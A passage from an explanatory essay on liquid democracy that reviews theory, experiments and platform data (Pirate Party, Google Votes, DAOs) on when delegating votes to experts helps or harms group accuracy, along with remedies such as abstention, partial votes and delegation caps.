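The model has one or more experts, all equally competent, and everyone knows who the experts are and how competent they are. Each other member has a competence between one half and the experts' level, and knows only their own. Errors are independent, and everyone wants the group to be right. Mooers and colleagues compare direct voting with a delegation rule, which lets a member delegate to an expert, and an abstention rule, which lets a member abstain. If there are several experts, the system picks one at random for each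 delegation. A coin flip breaks ties.

The voters are strategic, so each takes into account what the others are likely to do. In an equilibrium, no voter can do better by changing only their own choice. Mooers and colleagues study equilibria in which all non-experts follow the same rule. They prove that in these equilibria experts always vote, while non-experts vote if their competence is above a certain threshold and delegate (or abstain) if it is below.

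Their theorem says that in a finite group with at least two non-experts, some equilibrium with delegation is always more accurate than direct voting. The proof has two steps:

1. Everyone has the same goal, so the most accurate set of choices must be an equilibrium. If one member could do better by changing, it wouldn't be the most accurate.
2. Direct voting by everyone is not an equilibrium when members can delegate. A member whose competence is barely above one half loses almost nothing by giving up their own judgment, and the group gains from the expert's extra vote.

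Direct voting therefore can't be the most accurate option, and whatever is must include some delegation.

The second step fails for abstention if the group has an odd number of members. A nearly clueless member's vote then matters only when the others are evenly split. If that member abstains, a coin decides, and the coin is about as good as the member. Nobody gains by abstaining, so direct voting by everyone can be an equilibrium, and sometimes it beats every equilibrium with abstention. Suppose an expert has a competence of 0.7 and two other members average 0.65, with most of the possible values close to the expert's. Direct voting is right 74.1% of the time. The only equilibrium with abstention leaves the expert to decide alone, which is right 70% of the time. (In a group with an even number of members, abstention has the same guarantee as delegation.)

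The guarantee for delegation requires some chance that the group includes members who are close to guessing. With a single expert of competence 0.7 and an odd number of members, delegation can't beat direct voting if everyone's competence is at least about 0.604. The theorem also doesn't establish that voters will find the good equilibrium, and there may be bad ones too.

### How much there is to gain

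In the laboratory, Mooers and colleagues set the experts' competence at 0.7 and spread the other members' competence evenly between 0.5 and 0.7. One member in five was an expert.

| | Group of 5, one expert | Group of 15, three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct voting | 71.7% right | 83.2% right |
| Best equilibrium with delegation | 73.1% right (21% of non-experts delegate) | 84.3% right (16% delegate) |
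| Best equilibrium with abstention | 72.4% right (40% of non-experts abstain) | 84.9% right (40% abstain) |
| All non-experts abstain | 70.0% right | 78.4% right |

The group of five resembles the cooperative with an expert at 0.7 and four members at 0.6, where a single delegation raised accuracy from 71.7% to 72.0%. This group can reach 73.1% because the members who delegate know the least.

Only members with a competence below 0.543 should delegate in this group, even though the expert's competence is 0.7, because other members may be delegating too. For a member exactly at the threshold, two effects cancel out. There is a 48% chance that none of the other three non-experts delegates, in which case delegating raises the group's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. There is a 40% chance that exactly one of them does, in which case delegating gives the expert a third vote, which makes the expert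 a dictator and lowers the group's accuracy by 1.7 points.

Delegating more than this slowly reduces the gain. The next table uses the same model and assumes that only the least competent members delegate.

| Non-experts who delegate | Group of five is right |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| 21% | 73.1% |
| 43% | 72.3% |
| 50% | 71.8% |
| 75% | 70.4% |
| All | 70.0% |

A group of five that delegates at twice the best rate still does slightly better than direct voting, but at three and a half times the best rate it does about 1.3 points worse. Full delegation is also an equilibrium here, because once everyone else has delegated, one member's vote can't change the outcome.

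Mistakes do more harm in the group of 15. Its largest possible loss from a badly chosen threshold is more than six times its largest possible gain, and the range of thresholds at which delegation helps is half as wide as the range at which abstention helps.

### The laboratory experiment

Mooers and colleagues ran the experiment over Zoom with 300 people, mainly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. In each round, a computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box, and each participant received a message naming one colour. The screen showed how likely the message was to be correct and whether the participant was an expert in that round. Experts had to vote, while non-experts could vote or delegate in some sessions and vote or abstain in others. After each round, everyone saw where the prize had been and how the vote had gone, and the computer drew new experts.

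Each version of the experiment had 150 participants. In the first, people who delegated or abstained never said how they would have voted, so the researchers had to simulate the result of direct voting. In the second, the computer required everyone to vote in about half the rounds, and the researchers collected a vote from each participant every time.

Most people sensibly delegated or abstained less often when their message was more reliable. But they delegated between two and three and a half times as often as in the best equilibrium, while abstention was close to its best rate. Only seven of the 90 people who played in groups of five with delegation delegated every time they could, so participants weren't simply settling on the equilibrium in which everyone delegates. They weren't responding sensibly to one another either, because a member has less reason to delegate when the others delegate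 more.

Delegation gave fewer correct decisions than direct voting in three of the four combinations of group size and version. Abstention did at least as well as direct voting in all four. None of these differences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising because the rules differ by a point or two even in theory, and delegation and direct voting gave the same answer in more than 70% of decisions.

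To get more out of the data, the researchers simulated the experiment 100,000 times. Each time, they drew real participants at random, with the choices those people had made, and formed them into new groups. They then compared two rules only on the decisions where the rules disagreed, and noted which was right more often. Direct voting did better than delegation in 70% of the repetitions for groups of five and 67% for groups of 15.

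These figures are shares of repetitions, although the paper's introduction describes them as rates of correct answers. In the most common result for groups of five, delegation was right in about 46% of the disagreements and direct voting in 54%. The two rules disagreed in roughly a quarter of decisions, so delegation was right about two percentage points less often overall.

A share of 70% is also weak evidence that delegation is worse, since researchers usually want about 95% before they treat a difference as established. For groups of five, the share was 85% in the first version of the experiment and 55% in the second. The laboratory results show clearly that people delegate more than they should, but leave it unclear whether groups would be better off without delegation.

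### The moving dots

Mooers and colleagues worried that the laboratory set-up had encouraged delegation. Someone who reads that their own message is 55% reliable and the expert's is 70% will naturally compare the two numbers and forget about the other voters. Some participants also seemed to misunderstand the numbers, since about 10% of votes went against the voter's own message, mostly when that message was little better than a guess. Every message was also right more than half the time, which might favour direct voting.

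Their second experiment, which had no such numbers, used a standard task from vision research. In this task, 300 dots move on a screen for one second. Most move at random, but a few drift together to the left or right, and the viewer has to say which. The share of dots that moved together was 5% for groups of five and 15, and 3% for a group of 125, which made the task harder.

The researchers recruited 550 people through Mechanical Turk, half for delegation and half for abstention. After 120 training tasks, each person did another 120 that also counted towards a group decision. They first chose left or right, and then decided whether to vote. The experts were the top-scoring fifth of each group on the previous 40 tasks. Participants knew how many experts their group had, but not how good the experts were. They also didn't learn after each task whether they had been right.

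The experts were slightly better than the others. In the easier setting, they got 63% of the tasks right, compared with 58% for the others. In the harder one, the figures were 59% and 55.5%.

People again delegated more often than they abstained, by about 22 percentage points in both settings. In groups of five, delegation was more than twice as common as abstention. We can't compare these rates with a best rate because nobody knows what each participant believed about the others when choosing.

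Group accuracy rose from about 65% in groups of five to between 90% and 95% in the group of 125, and direct voting was the most accurate at every size. The table shows the results of the simulated repetitions for both experiments, again counting only decisions on which the two rules disagreed.

| Experiment | Group size | Repetitions in which direct voting beat delegation | Repetitions in which direct voting beat abstention |
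|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured boxes | 5 | 70% | 44% |
| Coloured boxes | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Moving dots | 5 | 87% | 58% |
| Moving dots | 15 | 97% | 69% |
| Moving dots | 125 | 95% | 48% |

The evidence against delegation is stronger in this experiment, partly because it produced many more decisions by the smaller groups (1,440 under each rule for groups of five). The loss was similar in size, however, with delegation again right in about 46% of disagreements in groups of five. The result for 125 people is less certain because it comes from a single group under each rule.

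Abstention performed about as well as direct voting. One experiment slightly favored abstention and the other direct voting, but none of the shares is far enough from 50% to show which is better.

### Overrated experts

At the end of the dots experiment, participants estimated how many tasks they and the experts had got right. They judged themselves well. On the easier setting, their average estimate was 58% and the true figure was 59%. But they overestimated the experts, putting their score at 71% on the easier setting, when it was 63%, and at 70% on the harder setting, when it was 59%.

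Mooers and colleagues attribute this to regression to the mean, since some experts had earned the title partly by luck. The participants' estimates were close to what the top fifth of scorers achieve within a single block of 20 tasks, and those scores include the luck. The participants therefore misidentified expertise even though the labels were correct.

An eight-point error in estimating an expert's accuracy is enough to change whether members should delegate. Under the log-odds rule, an expert who is right 63% of the time is worth 1.6 ordinary votes when other members are right 58% of the time, so nobody of average ability should delegate. An expert who is right 71% of the time would be worth 2.8 votes, which would justify one delegation in a group of five.

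People also acted on these beliefs. Those who thought highly of the experts delegated their vote more often, and those who thought highly of themselves did so less often. Their actual accuracy made no clear difference. The evidence on beliefs is thin, though, because it comes from two questions at the end, with a 25-cent reward for an answer within five points of the truth.

Overrating the experts can't fully explain the high rate of delegation. In the laboratory, everyone knew the experts' exact competence and still delegated too much. In the dots experiment, participants with the same beliefs were 23 to 25 percentage points more likely to delegate than to abstain.

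### Why people delegated so much

Mooers and colleagues offer two conjectures about what voters get wrong. The first, which they call correlation neglect, is that people underestimate what a group loses when several votes depend on one person's judgment, so they treat five votes from one expert as five votes' worth of expertise. Abstention carries less of this risk because everyone who votes still has only one vote.

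The second conjecture is equilibrium neglect, meaning that a member who is thinking of delegating compares themselves with the expert and forgets that other members are doing the same. If only those two people mattered, the less competent one would always be right to delegate. A member who is thinking of abstaining would instead ask who will be left to vote.

The best evidence for equilibrium neglect comes from laboratory participants whose messages were at least 65% reliable, close to an expert's 70%. Such a participant would vote if they thought about the whole group, but would still delegate if they thought only about the expert. In groups of five, these participants delegated 37% of the time but abstained only 9%. In groups of 15, they delegated 27% of the time and abstained 13%.

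The 37%, however, is an average of two very different results. People with such reliable messages delegated about 15% of the time in the first version of the experiment and about 60% in the second. Only 30 people in the second version played in groups of five with delegation. The effect had the same direction in both versions, but its size is uncertain.

These figures also fit correlation neglect, since a voter who doesn't see the harm in concentrating votes would delegate to anyone even slightly better. Mooers and colleagues have no separate evidence for that conjecture, but they suggest a test in which one person divides a number of votes among computerised experts of known competence. With no other voters to forget about, a person who gave the best expert too many votes would be showing correlation neglect.

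They also consider two other explanations, but the laboratory results don't support either. People may feel that abstaining is cowardly and delegating is responsible. That would lead to too little abstention, and in the laboratory abstention was about right. Or people may fear that too many ill-informed members are voting, which would be a reason both to delegate and not to abstain. Participants often saw how many others had delegated in the previous round. If this fear drove their choices, they should have delegated less after seeing that many others had, but there was almost no sign of this.

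That lack of response is some evidence against the second explanation. Equilibrium neglect would predict it, because people who ignore the other voters when they choose have no reason to react to news about them.

### When strategic voters can make delegation work

Dhillon and colleagues use a similar theory but reach a more favourable view of delegation. In their model, members can vote, delegate or abstain under the same rule, and some may be partisans. They prove that the best equilibrium with delegation is at least as accurate as the best one without it, even if voters can't see who is a partisan.

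This doesn't contradict the theorem by Mooers and colleagues, in which abstention sometimes beats delegation, because voters in their model never have both options. If members can already abstain, letting them delegate as well can't make the best equilibrium worse, because they are free not to delegate. According to Mooers and colleagues, the 2025 version of the work by Dhillon and colleagues shows that delegation definitely improves on abstention alone when voters differ enough in competence.

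Delegation is most clearly useful when some members know nothing, because the group loses no information when they give up their votes. Suppose four members have competences of 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6, and a fifth can only guess. If the fifth abstains and the other four vote, the group is right 77.0% of the time. If the 0.6 member abstains too, this rises to 80.7%. But if the fifth member delegates to the best one and the other four all vote, the group is right 82.1% of the time, which is as accurate as a single person who could see all four judgments and weigh them correctly.

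Uninformed members can also cancel out partisans' votes. If the electrician who wants the rewiring contract will vote that the building fails whatever the state of its wiring, one member who knows nothing about wiring can vote that it passes, which leaves the decision to the informed members.

The good equilibrium often requires identical members to do different things. Dhillon and colleagues give an example with nine voters, one with accuracy 0.7 and eight with accuracy 0.6. Ideally, exactly one of the eight would delegate to the expert, but they have no way of knowing which one. In a worse equilibrium, two members delegate to the expert, who then has three votes. The other six form three pairs, and in each pair one member delegates to the other.

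| Arrangement | Group is right |
|---|---|
| Direct voting | 75.7% |
| One member delegates to the expert | 75.9% |
| Two delegate to the expert, and three to one another | 72.0% |

No member acting alone can improve on the last arrangement. When the expert holds three votes, the ordinary members need to pool theirs to keep the expert in check, and each time they do, another member's judgment goes unused. Too much delegation can therefore persist even when every voter responds correctly to what the others are doing. Many of the laboratory participants, by contrast, would have done better to vote than to delegate.

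Coordination is easier when at least one member is very well informed. Dhillon and colleagues prove that voters can then reach the efficient result by ruling out choices that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Two rounds are enough, and members with the same information can all do the same thing, so they don't have to work out which of them should delegate. Without delegation, voters can't reach a single answer by the same reasoning.

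Mooers and colleagues calculated how much the expert's advantage matters. If the expert in a group of five has a competence of 0.9 and the others are spread between 0.5 and 0.7, direct voting is right about 79% of the time, and delegating to the expert is right 90% of the time. Over-delegation is no longer a danger in that case. But abstention works practically as well, because the expert also decides alone if everyone else abstains.

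*Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* (Campbell, Casella and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, had already reported that delegation did worse than both direct voting and abstention. Dhillon and colleagues, who knew of the experiments from that version, suggest that delegation might do better in tests where one voter is very well informed. Neither experiment tested this, since the experts were only 10 points better than the average non-expert in the laboratory and about five points better in the dots experiment. Both therefore tested delegation under conditions where a group has to use it sparingly.

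### What the experiments leave out

The experimenters labeled the experts for the voters. The labels were always right in the laboratory, and in the dots experiment the experts outscored the others on average. Outside the laboratory, voters may pick someone no better than themselves, as many did when choosing among people they knew, and the same amount of delegation would then do more harm.

Participants couldn't choose which expert received their vote. In groups with several experts, the computer distributed the delegated votes among them at random, so no expert could attract more votes through fame or a confident manner. Experts had to vote, which ruled out chains of delegation. Both rules protected the groups from a concentration of votes, but delegation still didn't outperform direct voting.

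The laboratory work also left out motives that might have favoured delegation. Elsewhere, people may delegate to someone who shares their values, or to avoid the effort of studying a question. Mooers and colleagues examined both motives in a model with one expert and two other members, and found that neither clearly favours delegation over abstention. A member who shares the expert's values gains from being able to delegate, but a member who disagrees with those values loses just as much when someone else delegates.

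Saving effort can also leave the group worse informed. Suppose the expert has a competence of 0.7, and each of the other two voters can raise theirs from 0.6 to 0.7 by studying the question. When the effort this takes falls within a narrow range, the only equilibrium with delegation is for both to give the expert their votes and not study, which makes the group right 70% of the time. Under the abstention rule, there is also an equilibrium in which one of them studies and all three vote, which makes the group right 74.2% of the time.

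Participants in the experiments also had no time to learn who was reliable or to discuss the question before voting. They made one quick judgment after another, with new experts in every laboratory round. A cooperative that decides a few questions a year could discuss who should delegate and agree that only one member will delegate. Members would then not have to guess what the others are doing, which is where the participants seem to have gone wrong.

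## Delegation on working platforms

The experiments used questions with known answers, but nobody in them had campaigned for votes or had much at stake. Political parties, companies and blockchain organisations have used delegation for decisions that matter to their members, with delegates who built reputations over months or years. These organisations' records cover far more votes than the experiments did, but rarely include the information needed to check whether a delegate was right.

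### LiquidFeedback in the German Pirate Party

The German Pirate Party, which campaigned for copyright reform and free access to information, adopted LiquidFeedback in May 2010. In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015), Kling, Kunegis and colleagues analysed daily copies of the party's database from August 2010 to November 2013. The data cover 13,836 users, 14,964 delegations and almost 500,000 votes on 6,517 proposals.

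Any member could make a proposal, which went to a vote if enough others supported it. Members could delegate all their votes, their votes in one of 22 policy areas, or their vote on a single issue. They could withdraw a delegation at any time. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (Grossi and Nitsche, 2026) explains that the software also suspends a delegation whenever the member votes directly. The party used the national platform to survey its members. Binding votes on policy still took place on paper, according to *Liquid Democracy*, an article on the website Shareable.

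Members voted publicly under pseudonyms, so others could look up how a possible delegate had voted, but not how often that person had been right. The journalist David Meyer described the delegated votes as the nearest thing the platform had to a reputation system (Meyer, 2012). Members who chose a delegate by how many votes that person already held were relying on other members' choices, which might all depend on one person's judgment, as with the neighbour who held 40 votes.

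Shared opinions seem to explain only some of members' choices of delegate. Before delegating, members had voted the same way as their future delegates 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two random members. Kling and colleagues infer that most members didn't choose delegates mainly for their political views. They may have been looking for competence, or for people who were active or well known. The median delegate voted on 64 issues, compared with 42 for members who had delegated at least once and eight for all voters.

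Most members received no delegations, and only 38 ever held more than 100. The inequality grew over the three years, while mutual delegations became rarer. This pattern would arise if members copied one another or if they gradually learned who was good, and the data can't distinguish the two. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) cites a report in *Der Spiegel* about a heavily backed professor whose "vote was like a decree" although he held no party office. A professorship is evidence of competence in one field, but a member who delegates all their votes to a professor relies on that person's judgment in every policy area.

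Kling and colleagues measured this power in two ways. A delegate had potential power over a proposal if it would pass with the delegate's votes in favour and fail with them against. The delegate exercised that power if the result would have been different without those votes.

Potential power grew roughly in proportion to the number of votes a delegate held, and faster than the standard indices of voting power predict. Those indices assume that members are as likely to reject a proposal as to approve it, but the average member approved 71% of proposals. Since a proposal typically needed two thirds of the votes, many results were close. Suppose 213 out of 300 votes favour a proposal that needs 200. A delegate who holds 20 of those votes could defeat it by switching sides. If the proposal needed only a simple majority, the delegate would have to hold at least 63 votes to defeat it.

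Delegates reversed the result in only about a third of the votes they could have decided. Kling and colleagues conclude that powerful members used their power wisely, perhaps because their votes were public and their supporters could withdraw at any time. But a third shows less restraint than it seems to. One of the two options in each vote matched what the others would have decided, so a delegate who tossed a coin would have reversed half of these results. The study's charts also leave out voters with more than 100 delegations, because there were too few of them for reliable statistics, so the charts give little evidence about the members who caused the most concern.

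Siding with the majority isn't necessarily wise either. Delegating to someone who always votes as the majority would have voted anyway changes nothing, and an expert is most useful when the majority is wrong. In an earlier section, agreement with others was a sign of competence only for members who judged independently. Members who went on to receive many delegations had approved proposals about as often as anyone else, but they became more likely to approve them once they held the votes. Kling and colleagues suggest that these delegates felt social pressure not to defeat a proposal single-handedly. If so, we can learn little about their judgment from their agreement with the majority.

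When the researchers removed all delegated votes from the counts, 84.9% of the results stayed the same. This shows what would have happened if everyone who delegated had abstained. The researchers compare it to direct democracy, but nobody knows how those members would have voted themselves. Delegation could have helped or harmed the party only in the other 15% of results, and the data don't show which it did.

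Grossi and Nitsche argue that counting received delegations exaggerates a delegate's influence, because influence shrinks along chains. In their model, everyone votes directly with a probability of one half, so someone at the end of a single chain of 10,000 delegators can expect to cast only about two votes. But someone with 10,000 direct delegators can still expect to cast 5,001. The objection also doesn't apply to Kling and colleagues' measures of potential and exercised power, which they calculated from the votes delegates actually cast.

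The concentration of votes reduced members' support for the system, whether or not the delegates were competent. After a party congress in 2011, members began to question whether a system with such powerful delegates was democratic, and many stopped using it.

### Google Votes

*Google Votes* (Hardt and Lopes, 2015) describes a system that a small group of Google engineers built on the company's internal social network. Between March 2012 and February 2015, about 15,000 employees used it to cast more than 87,000 votes on 370 issues. Over 73,000 of those votes were about food, such as which snacks to stock in the office kitchens. Others were about logos, T-shirts, the names of buildings' amenities and Java coding standards. The designers chose food because everyone cared about it and a bad decision would do the company little harm.

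Each issue belonged to one category, such as "food" or "events", and employees delegated by category. They could override a delegate by voting directly. The designers' guiding principle was that people who delegate must be able to see how their delegates use their votes. They went further and made every vote visible to all employees. When a delegate voted, the system notified the people whose votes the delegate was using, so they could object before the issue closed.

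Right after someone voted, Google Votes invited them to "Increase your voting power" by posting an advertisement that explained why others should delegate to them. The advertisement linked to the person's voting record, and people who delegated could see who else had done so. Employees sent 486 of these advertisements, and 355 delegations were in place when Hardt and Lopes wrote. They call the advertisements effective, but don't report how many of the delegations resulted from them.

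Only 3.6% of all votes were delegated, and most of those seem to come from a single event. In September 2013, almost 4,600 employees cast over 62,000 votes at a food fair in Mountain View, and 4.7% of these were delegated. That is about 2,900 of the roughly 3,100 delegated votes in the system's history. Only about 1% of the other votes were delegated. Hardt and Lopes give a vote count for only one delegate, who was at the fair, so we can't tell from their figures whether power became concentrated.

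That delegate was a vegan who advertised his expertise on the social network and on a mailing list for vegans. Fourteen people delegated to him. He probably knew more than most about which snacks were vegan, and his followers could check that. But they also needed someone who shared their diet, and perhaps their taste in snacks. A delegate's voting record is good evidence of what he likes, and that may be all voters need to know when they are choosing a frozen yogurt.

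Hardt and Lopes write that liquid democracy systems tend to be meritocracies, because people delegate to those who become more expert. They didn't test this with Google Votes. They could have done so on a small scale, because one team used it for a ballot of true-or-false trivia questions, which had correct answers, and the system recorded who voted and who delegated to whom. Hardt and Lopes mention the ballot only as an example of yes-or-no voting and give no scores. They did learn that a company can run such a system on an existing social network, and that people new to delegation can start by simply voting.

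### Blockchain organisations

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, are groups that use tokens on a blockchain to govern software and shared funds. Members usually have one vote per token rather than one each, so a few people who own most of the tokens can hold most of the votes even if nobody delegates.

Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki studied 18 of these organisations from 2021 to 2023, with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. Hall, in *What happens when anyone can be your representative*, reports that holders delegated only about 17% of voting power, and that the average delegate took part in only a third of votes. Delegation was most common among holders of medium to small amounts, and among people who already voted often. It therefore did little to draw in people who had been ignoring votes. (Hall advises the crypto research team of the venture capital firm Andreessen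 Horowitz, a large investor in one of the best-known of these organisations, Uniswap.)

Delegates who voted more often held more delegated tokens on average. Hall takes this as a sign that holders use at least some information when they choose delegates. That may be right, but the correlation could also arise because receiving votes makes people more active. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, cite research by Fang and colleagues that found this effect and also found that delegates may start to follow the majority.

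Activity is also only weakly related to good judgment. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2023) examined 21 organisations and found a large amount of pointless governance activity, so a delegate could have an excellent attendance record without deciding anything difficult.

In *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*, Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what attracts votes in Uniswap, an exchange for trading tokens. They followed the 84 accounts that were ever among the top five voters between September 2020 and April 2022, a period with 48 usable votes. On average, the largest voter cast 46% of the votes, and the two largest together cast 65%.

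Accounts that had made a proposal received about 59 times as many delegated votes as those that hadn't, and accounts that had made a successful one received about 31 times as many as the rest. Most accounts held no delegated votes on most days, so these ratios mainly reflect the difference between having some delegated votes and having none. Bongaerts and colleagues conclude that delegation depends at least partly on reputation or merit.

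Uniswap's rules provide another explanation. An account needed 2.5 million votes to put a proposal to the final, binding stage, where proposing was most clearly linked to delegated votes. Few accounts had that many votes of their own. Members may have delegated votes to people as a reward for making proposals, but most people also needed delegated votes before they could propose at this stage. Proposers can also use the votes they hold to help their own proposals pass, so having more votes may lead to success rather than result from it. Success also does little to distinguish proposers, since 38 of the 48 votes on proposals succeeded.

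Affiliation with Andreessen Horowitz mattered much more than proposals and multiplied delegated votes by around 3,000. Bongaerts and colleagues identified these affiliates from the firm's delegate programme, so many of the votes probably came from the firm and are little evidence of what other holders thought. In the 11 binding votes in which the firm took part, an affiliate voted against it only once. The researchers suspect that the firm was making its control look decentralised, though they add that other large voters agreed with one another about as often.

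They also found no sign that delegated votes rose or fell while proposals were open. Holders seem to treat delegation as a long-term appointment, and changing it costs a transaction fee. This is some evidence against the idea that delegates must keep earning their votes, although the researchers didn't test whether holders leave a delegate who makes a bad decision.

The concentration persists in more recent data. Messias and Ide examined five organisations up to June 2025, and the table shows three of them. ENS, the Ethereum Name Service, provides readable names for blockchain accounts, and Compound is a lending service. Uniswap's tokens carry no vote until their owner delegates them, so owners who want to vote directly must first delegate to themselves.

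| | Uniswap | Compound | ENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegations | 49,635 | 15,052 | 114,467 |
| Share that holders made to themselves | 92% | 83% | 29% |
| Most accounts delegating to one delegate | 454 | 344 | 6,614 |
| Delegates who together hold half the delegated power | 16 | 13 | 1 |

ENS has by far the most people delegating to others, and a single delegate there holds half of the delegated power. Hall points out that even the largest delegates usually hold only a small share of all tokens in circulation, and look so powerful because most tokens go unused. Both can be true, but only the votes cast decide the result.

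Many holders choose delegates on Tally, a website that several of these organisations use. Visitors can sort delegates by voting power, by the number of accounts delegating to them, or at random. None of these options ranks delegates by competence, and the first two steer newcomers to delegates who are already popular. Messias and Ide argue that this further concentrates voting power, and Hall advises against sorting delegates by the votes they hold, but neither source has measured how much the order affects choices on these sites. Messias and Ide also conclude that delegates often don't match their supporters' interests. However, their analysis of forum posts only groups 391 accounts by the topics they discuss, and doesn't compare supporters' interests with how delegates voted.

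*Democracy for DAOs* (2025) covers more than 3,000 proposals in 14 organisations on another blockchain, the Internet Computer, which offers incentives for taking part. Messias and Ide report that the study found high engagement. But high engagement wouldn't show that voters delegate to experts, because someone who is paid to take part has a reason to pick a delegate who always votes, whether or not that delegate votes well.

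Delegates may also have reasons to vote against their own judgment. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) reports that people can openly buy delegated voting power on individual proposals in Arbitrum, another large organisation. Like the electrician who wants the rewiring contract, a delegate who sells a vote has a financial reason to vote a certain way. Even if the question has a correct answer, we can no longer tell from the vote whether the delegate knew it.

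### Data that would show accuracy

The platforms recorded who voted, how they voted and who delegated to whom. To measure accuracy, researchers would also need to know which option was correct, but many of the decisions mixed facts with values. Kling and colleagues give the example of one member who proposes subsidies for wind turbines and another who proposes them for solar fields. The members could disagree about which subsidy would cut emissions more per euro, which is a factual question, or about how much the party should spend on cutting emissions, which depends on their values.

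Strnad suggests that for blockchain organisations with an economic purpose, the correct option is the one that leads to the higher token price. This standard has the advantage of reducing many considerations to one number. But the group can observe the price only under the option it chose, and the price moves for many unrelated reasons. A rise after a vote could mean that the members chose well or that the whole market went up that week.

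Platforms could also ask voters for forecasts as well as votes. Uniswap's members vote on spending from a common fund, so before each vote they could estimate the probability that the proposed project, if funded, would deliver working software within a year. A year later, the organisation could grade the forecasts using the Brier score. Separate forecasts would also help expose conflicts of interest. If a delegate gives a project a 10% chance of delivering and still votes to fund it, the delegate's supporters would have good reason to ask why.

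Forecasts of this kind can't be checked when members reject a project, because nobody finds out whether it would have delivered. The cooperative has the same problem if it opens the wall only when members vote that the wiring is unsafe. It would find its false alarms but miss the cases where members wrongly believed the wiring was safe. To get a fair sample, it would have to open a few walls at random. An organisation could likewise fund a few small projects by lottery.

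Even if the delegates are accurate, researchers can't tell whether delegation helped without knowing how the people who delegated would have voted. Berinsky and colleagues found this out by asking the delegators the same questions later. A platform could ask a random sample of delegators for their own answer before showing them their delegate's vote. It could then compare the delegates with the people who chose them, and the group's decision with the one it would have made by direct voting.

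Even with all this, most records would be short. The 18 organisations that Hall and Miyazaki studied averaged about 94 proposals each over three years, and a delegate who took part in a third of them would have voted 31 times. If every one of those votes had a known correct answer, a delegate with a competence of 0.7 would outscore one with 0.6 only about three times in four. The Pirate Party had longer records, with 54 members who voted more than 1,000 times, but there were no known correct answers to score their votes against.

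## Rules that limit the damage of a wrong choice

Most groups will never collect the records that would show who their experts are, but they can choose voting rules that reduce the harm from a wrong guess. The mildest such rule lets members who know little abstain.

### Full abstention

Members who abstain don't have to identify anyone as an expert. Strnad points out that abstaining has the same effect as delegating one's vote to everyone who votes, in proportion to the votes they cast. Abstaining therefore leaves the balance between the remaining voters unchanged. To decide whether to abstain, though, members still need a rough idea of how much they know themselves.

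Abstention helps most when several members would be guessing. Suppose three members each have a competence of 0.7 and two others can only guess. The group is right 72.1% of the time if all five vote, and 78.4% of the time if the two guessers abstain.

Members who know something should be slower to abstain. In the cooperative with one expert at 0.8 and four members at 0.6, direct voting is right 75.2% of the time. If one, two or three of the four abstain, and a coin breaks any ties, this drops to 72.0%, 74.4% or 70.0% respectively. It rises to 80% only if all four abstain and the expert decides alone. Still, people seem to handle abstention better than delegation, since the laboratory participants abstained at close to the best rate but delegated far too often.

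### Partial abstention

Full abstention is crude because a member with weak evidence must either cast a whole vote or throw the evidence away. Strnad's alternative is to let members cast a fraction of a vote. Each member casts

log(p / (1 − p)) / R

votes, where p is the member's own competence and R is a number that the group agrees on in advance. R must be at least as large as the highest log-odds in the group, so that nobody needs more than one vote.

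If the cooperative sets R at 5, the expert casts 0.28 votes and each of the others casts 0.08. These votes are in the same ratio as the log-odds weights, so the group is right 80.5% of the time, the best it can do when errors are independent. Nobody has to know who the expert is, or even that there is one. R doesn't need to be exact, and an R of 5 is high enough for members up to 99.3% competent. Strnad calculates that with an R of 20, a group with a member too competent for the formula would still be wrong at most about twice in a billion decisions.

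Delegation requires much more information than partial abstention to reach the same result. To transfer votes optimally, a member generally has to know who else will vote, how many votes each will cast, and how competent each is. With partial abstention, members need to know only their own competence and R.

Strnad assumes that members know their own competence exactly, and the benefits shrink quickly if they don't. If all four ordinary members think they are as good as the expert, everyone casts the same fraction of a vote, and the cooperative's accuracy falls to 75.2%, the same as under direct voting. Uneven overconfidence is worse. If one of the four believes they are right 95% of the time, that member casts 0.59 votes, more than the other three and the expert combined, and the group's accuracy drops to 60%.

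A lower R would limit this damage. If R is 1.39, the expert's own log-odds, the overconfident member can cast no more than the expert's one vote, and the group is right 76.5% of the time. The group therefore has to choose between giving an exceptional expert more weight and protecting itself from someone who only claims to be one. Strnad acknowledges that members' uncertainty about their own competence complicates the method, and that the weights may need adjusting if some members judge their own competence better than others do.

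Shared information causes a different problem. In Strnad's earlier example, 11 weak voters who repeat the same post can outvote a much better voter. They can fix this if each casts only an eleventh of their usual fraction, so that together they count as one weak voter. But each must then know that ten others are relying on the same post, and people rarely know this.

Partial abstention also doesn't help a group whose members are confidently wrong. In the example of the house with new sockets on old cable, the members who trusted the sockets would cast the largest fractions of their votes. Strnad's argument for the method is mathematical, and the abstention experiments described earlier allowed only whole votes, so neither shows whether people can use fractions sensibly.

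A delegate who has collected too many votes could also use partial abstention, casting only some of them. Strnad imagines a voter who is right 73.1% of the time and holds 27,000 of 30,000 votes, while 3,000 others hold one each and are right 52.5% of the time. The group is right 73.1% of the time if this voter casts all 27,000 votes, but 99.7% of the time if the voter casts only ten. This works only if the voter cares more about the group being right than about winning.

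### Caps on votes received

A group that doesn't want to rely on its delegates' restraint can cap the number of votes each may cast. Members still have to choose a delegate, but the organisers can enforce the cap by counting votes, without knowing anyone's competence.

The table shows how a cap works in a group of 101. Everyone except the delegate has a competence of 0.6 and believes that the delegate's competence is 0.8. Members who can't delegate vote directly.

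| Votes the delegate casts | Delegate's true competence is 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct voting) | 98.1% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 97.6% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 88.6% |
| 51 or more | 80.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |

A cap of three votes almost eliminates the harm from a bad choice, but it also leaves little to gain from a good one. With a cap of ten, which is less than a tenth of the votes, the group still loses nine percentage points if the delegate is usually wrong.

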